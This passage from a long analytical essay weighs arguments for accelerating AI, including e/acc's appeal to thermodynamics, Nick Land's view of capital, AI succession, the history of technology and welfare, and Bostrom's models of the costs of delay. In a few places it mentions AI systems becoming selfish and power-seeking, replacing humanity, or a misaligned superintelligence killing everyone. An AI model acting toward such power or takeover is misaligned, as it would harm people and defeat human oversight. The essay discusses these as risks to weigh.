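Even if all the science were right, the recommendation to accelerate would need another premise. David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that writers on morality move from how things are to how they ought to be without explaining the step. The missing premise here is that people should promote whatever the universe tends towards, which few people believe once it is stated. For most of history, nearly half of all children died before they grew up, and doctors were right to fight that tendency.

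An accelerationist could choose a more attractive premise, such as that people should spread life and intelligence. That premise may well have some merit, but it supports the conclusion without any help from physics. Someone who accepted it would have the same reason to spread life even if thermodynamics worked against them, though they could use physics to estimate how hard it would be.

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, criticized this kind of reasoning in his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but argued that immoral feelings had too, so the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist. He also pointed out that "fittest" doesn't mean "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens. Huxley concluded that society makes ethical progress by combating the cosmic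 process, not by imitating it.

Huxley probably exaggerates the conflict between evolution and ethics, since evolution also produced parental love and cooperation. But anyone who wants to follow nature's example in cooperating but not in killing is choosing between natural tendencies, and needs a standard for making that choice.

The philosopher G. E. Moore made a different criticism in *Principia Ethica* (1903), aimed at Herbert Spencer, who had described good conduct as relatively more evolved conduct. Moore argued that if "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether more evolved conduct is good would be as silly as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. But the question is a sensible one. Moore called the mistake of identifying goodness with a natural property the naturalistic fallacy. He also noticed that Spencer didn't base his ethics on evolution alone, because he thought life was worth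 having only if it brought more pleasure than pain. Beff Jezos and bayeslord similarly fall back on "utility".

Philosophers have since found a gap in Moore's argument. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. An accelerationist could likewise claim that goodness turns out to be energy capture. But chemists had evidence, since their theory explained how water behaves. The claim about goodness would have to explain our moral judgments at least roughly as well, and it explains them badly because it implies that the useless data centre is better than the vaccine.

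Some defenders of e/acc give an evolutionary reply. They argue that because cultures also compete, the values that survive will be those that help their holders grow, so "is" and "ought" will eventually converge. This may correctly predict what people will believe, but it doesn't show that they will be right. Some slave-owning empires conquered neighbours who kept fewer slaves. If they had conquered everyone and persuaded them that slavery was good, slavery would still have been wrong.

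### If resistance is futile

Another reply is that nobody can resist the process anyway. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes the movement's manifesto as saying that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". Mother Jones reports that e/acc fans consider faster innovation both morally good and inevitable.

The claim that an outcome is inevitable doesn't support the claim that it is good. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but that doesn't make it a good outcome. If a bad outcome is truly unavoidable, we have a reason to stop trying to prevent it, but no reason to help it along. We may also have a good reason to delay it, as doctors do when they prolong patients' lives.

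An inevitable outcome also needs no advocates. If AI will advance at the same speed whatever anyone does, manifestos for acceleration are as pointless as open letters against it. But if manifestos can speed it up, opponents can presumably slow it down. *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation* makes a related point, that someone who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity.

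A more careful accelerationist could say that the outcome is inevitable but its timing is not. This position is consistent, and it gives advocates something to do. But the dispute is about timing, and the position concedes that delay is possible, so the accelerationist still has to explain why sooner is better. Competition between countries or companies might make AI very hard to slow down in practice, but that difficulty would come from rivalry rather than thermodynamics.

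### Nick Land on capital

The idea that capitalism is a kind of intelligence is older than e/acc, and Beff Jezos and bayeslord credit it to Nick Land. Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and drew on the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Deleuze and Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path was to withdraw from the world market or to go further in the market's direction and "accelerate the process".

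In Land's account, capital is a process that improves itself. A firm spends its profits on better machines, which let it produce more cheaply and earn more to spend on still better machines. Prices and accounts measure how well each attempt worked. Computers then take over more of the calculating and designing, so each round of improvement makes the next one easier and depends less on people. "Machinic Desire" (1993) describes the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an "artificial intelligent space", which has to assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity.

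Land didn't promise that any of this would be good for us. When another writer proposed versions of accelerationism more attentive to the climate crisis, the Twitter account @Outsideness, which Land used, replied that accelerationism was meant to "raze all of this moral exhortation", according to Xenogothic's *How Green Was My Velocity* (2019). This makes his position more consistent than e/acc's. If he draws no moral conclusion from the process, Hume's objection doesn't apply to him, but he also gives engineers no reason to help speed it up.

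His account is partly right as a description, since engineers do use computers to design better computers. But a loop like this doesn't have to keep speeding up, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. American output per person has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century, through electrification, the car and the internet, without any lasting acceleration. AI could change that by doing the research itself, but whether it does depends on what AI can do, not on the nature of capital.

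Calling a market intelligent without qualification is also misleading. Markets are good at finding out what people will pay for and how to make it more cheaply, but the cigarette industry excelled at both while selling a harmful product.

### AI as humanity's successor

Land's story ends with machines replacing people, and some advocates of AI welcome a version of that ending. In the e/acc notes, Verdon (as Beff Jezos) considers himself a post-humanist. Beff Jezos and bayeslord argue that most free energy lies outside the solar system, and that intelligence will have to move to non-biological bodies to reach it. They expect future generations to see our attachment to the human form as we see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

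Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), also thinks people should prepare for AI to succeed them. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he gave four reasons to expect it:

1. Humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
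3. They won't stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things tend to gain resources and power.

Sutton suggests that we could think of such AIs as our offspring and take pride in them.

His forecast may be right, but countries without a common government have sometimes cooperated against a shared danger, as they did when they phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Even a correct forecast wouldn't show that succession is good. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a similar forecast in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that competition will favour AIs that are selfish and good at getting power, so people should try to prevent competition from deciding the outcome.

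Advocates of AI successors are right that a mind's importance shouldn't depend on whether it is made of carbon or silicon. If an AI could suffer or fall in love, it would be prejudice to give its welfare no weight. But people can care about an AI's welfare without agreeing to be replaced. Comparing their reluctance to the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth doesn't help the case for replacement, because that belief is a factual mistake and wanting your daughter to live isn't.

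Sutton's comparison with offspring is better, since parents hope their children will outlive them and do things they couldn't. But we wouldn't feel that way about children who killed their parents for an inheritance, so a great deal depends on how the succession happens. If people lived full lives and freely chose to have fewer children while AI flourished alongside them, someone with a person-affecting view would have much less to object to than if an AI killed everyone in 2040.

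Beff Jezos and bayeslord also argue that if every species in our ancestry had feared evolutionary forks, we would never have existed. That is true, but we are glad the forks happened because they led to us. They may have looked worse to the Neanderthals, who died out after modern humans spread into their territory.

A future without humans would be far worse still if our successors felt nothing. Bostrom imagined such a society in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it a Disneyland without children, full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them. The e/acc notes say there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligence, because unconscious systems would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones.

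In philosophy, a zombie is usually a being that behaves exactly like a conscious one but has no experiences. By definition, it could not lose a competition for lack of consciousness. The notes may only mean that unconscious systems would be less capable in practice. This is possible, since on some theories consciousness is the way a mind shares information among its parts, and a capable AI might need something similar. But on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, an ordinary digital computer could reach any level of capability without being conscious to any significant degree. Chess programs already beat every human player, and hardly anyone thinks they have experiences. If consciousness uses energy and an unconscious system can do the same work without using that energy, competition would favour the unconscious system.

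Even conscious successors might have terrible lives. Pain evolved because it helped animals survive, and a process that selects AIs for growth could also select for misery if miserable AIs worked harder. So before handing the future to these successors, people would want to know whether they were conscious and whether their lives were worth living.

Nobody yet knows how to find out whether AI successors would be conscious, which is a reason to wait, even for people who would welcome successors. Suppose a successor civilisation could last a billion years, all equally good. Spending a thousand years studying consciousness first would lose one millionth of that value. On an impersonal view, the wait would be worth it if it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than about one in a million.

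## The historical record of technology and human welfare

Arguments from physics persuade few people outside e/acc. A far more common argument for faster AI development is based on history.

1. The major technologies of the past two centuries, taken together, made human life much better.
2. People often predicted that a new technology would bring disaster, and they were usually wrong.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that matter.
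4. So AI will probably make life better, and today's alarms about it are probably wrong.

The argument is inductive: if the premises are true, they make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. The first premise has the best evidence.

### Two centuries of gains

In Sweden, which has kept population statistics since 1749, 40 per cent of children died before they were 15 in the three decades after 1750, according to Our World in Data. The figure was about 45 per cent in France and about half in Bavaria. Freethink's *How child mortality fell from 40% to 3.7% in 200 years* gives the worldwide figures for deaths before the age of five. UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports that deaths under five have more than halved since 2000, to 4.9 million in 2024.

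Global life expectancy rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*. Infant deaths pulled down the 1900 average, so 32 was not the age at which adults usually died, but life expectancy rose for older people too. The pandemic interrupted the rise. Daily Sabah's *Global life expectancy returns to pre-Covid levels, new research shows* reports that one large study found the world had recovered by 2023, while WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) reports that the recovery is still incomplete. In either case, the setback was small compared with the 41-year gain.

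Extreme poverty, which the World Bank defines as living on less than $3 a day, fell from around 60 per cent of the world's population in 1950 to about 10 per cent today. Mahler (2026) warns in *Extreme Poverty* that the early figures are very uncertain. Few countries surveyed household incomes then, so researchers estimate poverty by working backwards from economic growth, using strong assumptions about how much of it reached the poor. Using the 1950 figure to prove that growth reduces poverty is therefore partly circular.

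Much of the increase in life expectancy has come from technology. The demographer Samuel Preston showed in 1975 that life expectancy at a given level of national income was higher in the 1960s than in the 1930s. He attributed 75 to 90 per cent of the worldwide gain in that period to factors other than rising income, and better medicine and public health are the obvious candidates.

Progress on poverty and child deaths has slowed recently. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) counts 811 million people in extreme poverty, the same share of humanity as in 2019. UNICEF finds that the fall in child mortality has slowed by more than 60 per cent since 2015, and that proven, cheap measures could prevent most of the remaining deaths. Most of these children die for lack of things that other people have had for decades, so faster invention isn't the obvious remedy. An accelerationist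 could plausibly reply that AI might make the proven measures cheaper still, for instance by helping a village nurse to diagnose malaria.

### The failed alarms

Optimists often cite the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famine on that scale did not occur, largely because farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice.

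Optimists have made bad forecasts too. Crawford recalls that the industrialist Andrew Carnegie still believed in January 1914 that international peace would soon prevail. Crawford also describes people using X-rays for amusement at parties, before anyone knew that they cause cancer. And some warnings look mistaken only because people acted on them, as they did to protect the ozone layer. A fair test of past predictions would include the hopeful ones as well as the gloomy ones, and wouldn't count a warning as false because people heeded it.

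### How much innovators keep

Andreessen's claim that innovation is philanthropic by 50 to 1 comes from William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), which used data on American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. Nordhaus treated an innovation as a fall in production costs, and asked how much of the saving a firm keeps as extra profit before rivals copy the innovation and prices drop. By comparing profits with productivity growth, he estimated that firms keep about 7 per cent of the saving at first, and he judged that this extra profit then shrinks by about 20 per cent a year.

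Suppose an invention saves $100 a year for ever. The firm keeps $7 in the first year and 20 per cent less each year after that. If we discount future money at 9 per cent a year, the savings are worth about $1,100 today and the firm's extra profits about $24. The profits are therefore 2.2 per cent of the savings, which matches Nordhaus's estimate.

The estimate depends on competition. If one company had an AI system that nobody could copy, it might keep half the saving at first and lose only 2 per cent of its extra profit each year. By the same calculation, it would end up with about 41 per cent of the value. The estimate also covers only how firms and everyone else divide the gains from cheaper production. Nordhaus didn't subtract harm to third parties, so by his method a fuel additive that saved drivers money but poisoned their children would count as a benefit to the public.

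### Engels' pause

Workers may wait a long time for their share of the gains. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, found that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. From 1840 to 1900, however, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

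Allen explains both periods with one model. New machines increased the demand for capital, so the rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent to over 20. Factory owners invested much of that profit in more buildings and machines. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages rose along with output.

In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) argues that the gap was much smaller. He calculates that Allen's method should have shown output rising by 39 per cent, not 46. With newer data, he finds that output per worker rose by about 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820 and real earnings by about 12 per cent. The gap widened after 1820 but was small again by 1850. In his figures, labour's share of national income changed little, and profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners. Other historians are more optimistic still. Gregory Clark's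 wage series, for example, rises by 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840, though neither Allen nor Crafts finds it convincing.

This dispute matters to the argument over accelerating AI. If Allen is right, technology advanced faster than the capital that workers needed to share in its benefits, and faster invention might have made the pause worse. Crafts thinks the main problem was that productivity grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year while the population was growing fast, in which case faster invention would probably have helped. He also denies that the period is a precedent for a future in which AI makes a country much richer at its workers' expense. But even on his figures, average earnings took fifty years, from 1770 to 1820, to rise by 12 per cent.

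Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give more weight to power in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that higher productivity raises wages only if the technology makes an additional worker more valuable to employers and workers are strong enough to claim part of the gain. One of their examples is the cotton gin of 1793, which removed seeds from cotton quickly and made the crop profitable across the American South. The gin made the labour of enslaved people more valuable, but their owners took the proceeds. The number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

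Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the later rise in British wages to trade unions, wider voting rights, and technologies such as the railways that created new kinds of work. The timing of the political reforms fits this explanation less well, because wages were already rising in the 1840s and most working men couldn't vote until 1867 or later. The railways fit better, since companies were building them rapidly in the 1840s.

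Recent evidence also suggests that institutions matter. Mahler identifies 43 countries that are not on course to bring extreme poverty down to 10 per cent by 2050, and all but 10 of them suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption. Poverty can cause these problems as well as result from them, so the pattern doesn't prove that weak institutions are the original cause. But the same medicines and machines exist everywhere, so some other factor must explain why they help much less in some countries.

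The World Bank points out that nearly all poor households have only one productive asset, their capacity to work. Past technologies mostly benefited such households by making their work worth more. If AI makes it worth less, they will need some other way to share in the gains.

### Whether more income makes people happier

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin found that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that average happiness had not clearly risen since 1946, although the country had become much richer. One explanation is that people judge their income by comparing it with their neighbours', and that comparison stays the same if everyone's income doubles.

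Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, that countries tended to become happier as they grew, and that there was no income beyond which the effect stopped. Their results fit a simple formula:

*W* = *a* + *b* × ln(*Y*)

where *W* is average well-being, *Y* is income per person, and *a* and *b* are constants. They estimated *b* at between 0.3 and 0.4 when well-being is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Taking 0.35, each doubling of income adds about 0.24 of a standard deviation, whether the income doubles from $1,000 or from $50,000.

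Easterlin replied that Stevenson and Wolfers had mistaken short-run changes for long-run ones. Happiness and income both fall in a recession and recover afterwards, but he found no relationship between their trends over ten years or more. His best example is China, where income per person rose at least fourfold between 1990 and 2010 but life satisfaction did not rise. He and his colleagues attributed this to unemployment and the loss of the security that state jobs had provided. Stevenson and Wolfers accept that the United States grew richer without growing happier, but regard it as an exception.

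The dispute remains open, so it is risky to rest a case on either answer. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* lists, among the reasons for rich countries to stop pursuing growth, that extra income does little for people whose needs are already met. Stevenson and Wolfers looked for such a threshold and couldn't find one. Their formula offers little support to accelerationists either. It implies that an extra $1,000 a year does about 70 times as much for someone who earns $1,000 as for someone who earns $100,000, so the benefit of income from AI depends heavily on who receives it.

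Happiness surveys also leave out one of technology's greatest benefits, the lives it has saved, because researchers can interview only the living. If a vaccine saves a child who grows up to be as happy as the average person, the national average stays the same. Even if Easterlin is right about income, the fall in child mortality was an enormous gain.

### Japan's reactors and leaded petrol

Accelerationists often cite nuclear power as a case in which caution did harm. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths since 1971 by replacing fuels that pollute the air. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors, and by May 2012 none was running.

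Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effects of Japan's nuclear shutdown after the 2011 Fukushima accident in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). Power companies imported more fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions, so people used less heating in cold weather. The economists estimate that this caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities that hold 28 per cent of Japan's population. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that campaigns to save electricity also raised mortality, especially on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning.

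By comparison, the Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident. Neidell and his colleagues cite 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, and Fukushima Prefecture's count of disaster-related deaths later passed 2,300. Much of the harm on both sides therefore came from efforts to avoid radiation.

Leaded petrol is an example of a technology whose hasty adoption caused harm. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. The next year five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. The makers suspended sales in 1925, and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A government committee examined a few hundred men over several months, found no good grounds for a ban, and recommended further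 research. Sales resumed in 1926, and the industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades.

In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that exposure to lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that ending the use of leaded petrol worldwide prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. That figure depends on many assumptions about lead and disease, but even a tenth of it would be more than 120,000 deaths a year.

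Two cases do not show that haste is always deadlier than caution. Both are extreme, which is partly why researchers can estimate the harm involved. Japan also gave up a technology that was already heating people's homes, whereas a government that delays an untested AI system takes away nothing that people already rely on. That kind of delay harms the people the system would have helped, who are harder to count.

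### Sooner, or better chosen

With leaded petrol, General Motors chose the wrong technology as well as moving too fast. Its engineers already knew that ethanol prevented engine knocking, but the company could patent the use of the lead compound. Hurrying ethanol to market instead would also have been acceleration, and far fewer children would have breathed in lead.

Long-run data on human welfare cover periods before and after vaccines, engines and electricity, but they can't show what would have happened if the same inventions had all come ten years sooner. Cowen's compounding argument gives a reason to care about the timing of growth, but it rests on arithmetic rather than historical evidence.

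Sulfa drugs, the first effective treatment for many bacterial infections, became widely available in the United States in 1937. Seema Jayachandran, Adriana Lleras-Muney and Kimberly Smith estimated in 2010 that these drugs cut deaths among women in childbirth by 24 to 36 per cent in the few years after 1937. Thousands more mothers would have lived if the drugs had arrived earlier.

But that same year a Tennessee company sold a liquid version of a sulfa drug without testing whether it was poisonous. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical related to antifreeze, and the mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. A brief trial on animals would have revealed the danger. Someone could want much faster medical research and still insist that each drug be tested before it is sold.

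### The urn of inventions

The New World's *The death of 'progress'* accepts that people live longer and eat better than they did a century ago, but calls it a "phantasm" to suppose that they could have had these gains without nuclear weapons, industrialised genocide and environmental destruction. An optimist can accept this and still judge the overall record to be good, since life expectancy more than doubled despite two world wars, but it is harder to weigh those gains against a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

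In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't make everyone forget an invention.

Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. Building one requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only states have managed it. Bostrom asks us to imagine that anyone could have made a bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, in which case cities could hardly have survived. Physicists in the early 1930s had no way of knowing that bombs would be hard to make, so he thinks we avoided this outcome more through luck than wisdom.

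A long run of safe draws is evidence that black balls are rare. Suppose people have drawn 1,000 balls and none was black. If 0.3 per cent of the balls were black, the chance of such a run would be 0.997^1000, or about 5 per cent, so we could be fairly confident that the true share was lower. But a 0.3 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 24 million deaths on average, so even this record wouldn't show that the next draw was safe enough.

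The calculation is also too favourable to the optimist. If a black ball kills everyone, nobody is left to record it, so survivors will always count zero such balls, however common they are. Near misses and smaller disasters provide better evidence, because people live to study them. In 1954, for example, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a nuclear reaction.

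Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn is imperfect, because people don't invent at random and can delay technologies that look dangerous. Some beneficial technologies also protect against destructive ones, as a fast way of making vaccines would protect against an engineered virus. Accelerationists can reasonably make this point in reply, though it supports speeding up vaccines more than speeding up everything. Bostrom's own remedies include much more surveillance and stronger global government, which could do terrible damage in the wrong hands.

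The record is even weaker evidence if AI differs from earlier technologies. In nineteenth-century America, railways increased the demand for working horses for decades, because people and goods still had to get to and from the station. That growth was a poor guide to the effect of later engines. Cars and tractors replaced horses, and the country's horse and mule population fell from over 20 million in the early twentieth century to only about 3 million by 1960. Unlike horses, people own property and can vote, but workers have also benefited from machines that still needed someone to run them.

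No earlier machine could form a plan and carry it out against its owner's wishes. The closest precedents may be living things that people released on purpose. In 1935 Australian scientists introduced cane toads to eat the beetles that damaged sugar cane. The toads mostly ignored the beetles, poisoned native predators that tried to eat them, and spread across northern Australia, where there may now be 200 million. Many other introduced species were beneficial or had little effect, so this example doesn't show that AI will end badly. But Australians still haven't found a way to get rid of the toads, even though the toads had no plans and weren't trying to avoid capture.

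## Calculations of what delay costs in lives

Some writers have tried to calculate how many people would die if AI came a year later. Nick Bostrom has made two such calculations, which support opposite conclusions about delay, largely because "Astronomical Waste" (2003) counts everyone who might ever live, while his 2026 paper on superintelligence counts only people alive now.

### A hundred trillion lives a second

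Bostrom's 2003 paper estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars, and that each could support ten billion people, for a total of 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for a century, a century's delay loses 10²³ lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10¹³ lives a second, which Bostrom rounded to 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion. If people could also live as software on computers powered by the stars, his estimate rises to 10²⁹ lives a second.

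Despite this apparently overwhelming case for haste, Bostrom argued that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should care more about lowering the risk of extinction than about avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a good future lasted a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of it, while extinction would lose all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 1 per cent of a billion years, or 10 million years. The argument supports almost any delay that lowers the risk, but not one that leaves it unchanged.

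Many people doubt that someone who is never conceived has lost anything. On this view, a couple who decide against a third child haven't deprived anyone of a life. People who hold it won't count the hundred trillion as deaths, and they will want to know how delay affects people who already exist.

### Whether delay is murder

Andreessen writes in his manifesto that if people prevent an AI from existing, the deaths it would have prevented are "a form of murder".

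Andreessen's claim that delay is a form of murder is false if taken literally, because murder normally requires an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and a regulator who holds back a model for safety tests does not intend either. But he may only mean that delay is about as wrong as killing. Most people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. A man who spends $5,000 on a holiday could have given it to a malaria charity and probably saved a child, yet hardly anyone calls him a murderer. If failing to save were as bad as killing, an investor who put $5 million into a photo app instead of the charity would have done something as bad as killing about a thousand children.

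However, a ban on AI not only fails to help but also stops other people from helping. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company working to automate all jobs, compares it to holding a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. Doing that would wrong the patient terribly, so the comparison is a good reply to the charge that Andreessen ignores the difference between killing and letting die. But suppose the surgeon's equipment might leak a gas that would kill everyone in the hospital. Someone who made the surgeon wait for an inspection wouldn't be murdering the patient, even if the patient died during the inspection and the equipment turned out to be safe.

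Barnett's surgeon also has an operation that works. A health minister who banned insulin would know that diabetics would die, but an AI system that nobody has built might lead to a cure in 2032, in 2050 or never, and researchers might have found the cure without it. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker supplied better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. If thalidomide had been harmless, her caution would have kept a useful drug from Americans, but she would still have acted reasonably on the evidence she had.

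Uncertain deaths still count, so if a cure would save a million people a year, a rule with a 10 per cent chance of delaying it by a year causes 100,000 deaths on average. The deaths that AI might cause have to be counted in the same way. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million deaths on average, which is more than the 62 million people who die each year from all causes (about 170,000 a day). Anyone who considers delay a form of murder would therefore have to say the same of hurrying to release an AI system with a 1 per cent extinction risk.

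### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's 2026 paper starts from the figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since ageing and disease will kill us anyway. He compares building it to risky surgery for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette, because the patient will die soon without the operation, while a roulette player can put down the gun and be perfectly safe.

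Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view. Thornley (2024) explains in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that such views typically don't require us, other things being equal, to create extra people or make their existence more likely. So Bostrom counts only the years of life that living people would lose to extinction. He has since said that he wouldn't endorse this as the correct view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view.

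In his simplest model, people launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07 per cent. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

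(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the comparison would be between 40 years and 60, and the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as the present ones, it would be 67 per cent.

Bostrom claims only that people's life expectancy would rise even at a 97 per cent risk, not that such a risk is acceptable. A reader on the LessWrong forum illustrated the difference with a hypothetical plan to give 3 per cent of people 1,400 years each by killing the other 97 per cent. Total years of life would rise slightly, from 320 billion to 336 billion, but the plan would be monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, and that some people care about how unequal the results are. Both replies are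 reasonable, but they imply that adding up years of life doesn't settle which risks we may take.

Bostrom also points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment. Other readers objected that survival could be worse than death, for example if a few people used an obedient AI to keep everyone else in servitude. Bostrom's models treat death as the worst outcome. But if centuries of happy life count in favour of taking a risk, centuries of misery must count against it. A 10 per cent chance of 1,400 miserable years could cancel out a 10 per cent chance of 1,400 happy ones.

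### How long to wait

In practice people can also launch later, after safety researchers have lowered the risk. The example below uses the assumptions from Bostrom's first appendix, but the arithmetic is not his.

- Before launch, each person has a 1/40 chance of dying per year, written *m*₀.
- After a successful launch, the chance is 1/1,400, written *m*₁.
- The risk *p* that a launch kills everyone starts at 50 per cent and falls continuously at a rate *r* of 10 per cent a year.

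Waiting a year gives people another year of ordinary life and makes the launch safer. At first the risk falls by 5 percentage points a year, which is worth 0.05 × 1,400, or 70 years of life per person. But each person also has a 1 in 40 chance of dying before the launch and missing a 50 per cent chance of 1,400 years, an expected loss of 1/40 × 0.5 × 1,400, or 17.5 years. So at the start, waiting a year gains each person 71 years and loses 17.5.

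As the risk gets smaller, there is less of it left to remove, and dying before the launch means missing a better chance of a long life. Waiting pays as long as

1 + 1,400 × *r* × *p* > 1,400 × *m*₀ × (1 − *p*)

Dividing both sides by 1,400 and rearranging gives

*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*) = (0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.1) ≈ 0.194

People should therefore wait until the risk is about 19 per cent. Since *p* = 0.5 × e^(−0.1*t*) after *t* years, this takes

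*t* = 10 × ln(0.5 / 0.194) ≈ 9.5 years

The appendix contains the same formula for *t*. Bostrom's table of waiting times gives 9.4 years for this case because his risk falls slightly faster, ending each year 10 per cent lower than it started. The table seems to contain a mistake. For a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, it gives 14.3 years, the same as for an 80 per cent risk, but his formula gives about 31.

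Waiting 9.5 years raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 900. About a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch, which then has a 19 per cent chance of killing the rest. Someone alive today therefore has a 64 per cent chance of reaching the long life, up from 50 per cent with an immediate launch.

Under the formula, it is best to launch at once if the risk starts at 5 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, because that risk is already below the threshold. The best wait is also short when safety research is very slow, because people die while the risk hardly changes, or very fast, because the work is soon done. The wait is longest when the initial risk is very high and research reduces it slowly but appreciably.

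### Discounting and better lives

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. The waiting times below are his and assume a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The risk at launch follows from each waiting time.

| Assumptions | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
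| Discounted, and life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, with extra years worth less the longer a life already is | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting makes people more careful in the second row because it reduces the value of distant centuries much more than that of the next few decades. It also changes the result for the original choice between launching now and never. The break-even risk of 97 per cent assumes that a year of life in the thirty-second century is worth as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, 1,400 years of expected life are worth only about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18, so the break-even risk falls to about 44 per cent.

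The last row takes into account that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom bases the strength of this preference on studies in which people chose between ordinary lifespans. Those studies may be a poor guide to how people feel about a gamble on living for centuries.

The death rate is a less obvious assumption but has a larger effect. With more realistic rates, Bostrom's own method gives a much longer wait. The model assumes that 1 in 40 people, or 2.5 per cent, die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day among 8.2 billion people is only about 0.76 per cent a year. The world's population is young, so most people now alive will die later than the model assumes. At 0.76 per cent, the formula above gives a wait of nearly 21 years, until the risk is about 6 per cent. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they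 age, but even at 1.2 per cent a year the wait would be 16 years.

Bostrom agrees that the wait would be longer still if doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years. Several readers complained that he never estimates how likely such progress is. He answered that progress has been slow so far, and that even a successful treatment might be too expensive to reach most people soon. The same worry applies to treatments discovered by a superintelligence, since many children still die for lack of cheap measures that already exist.

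### Fast to capability, then a pause
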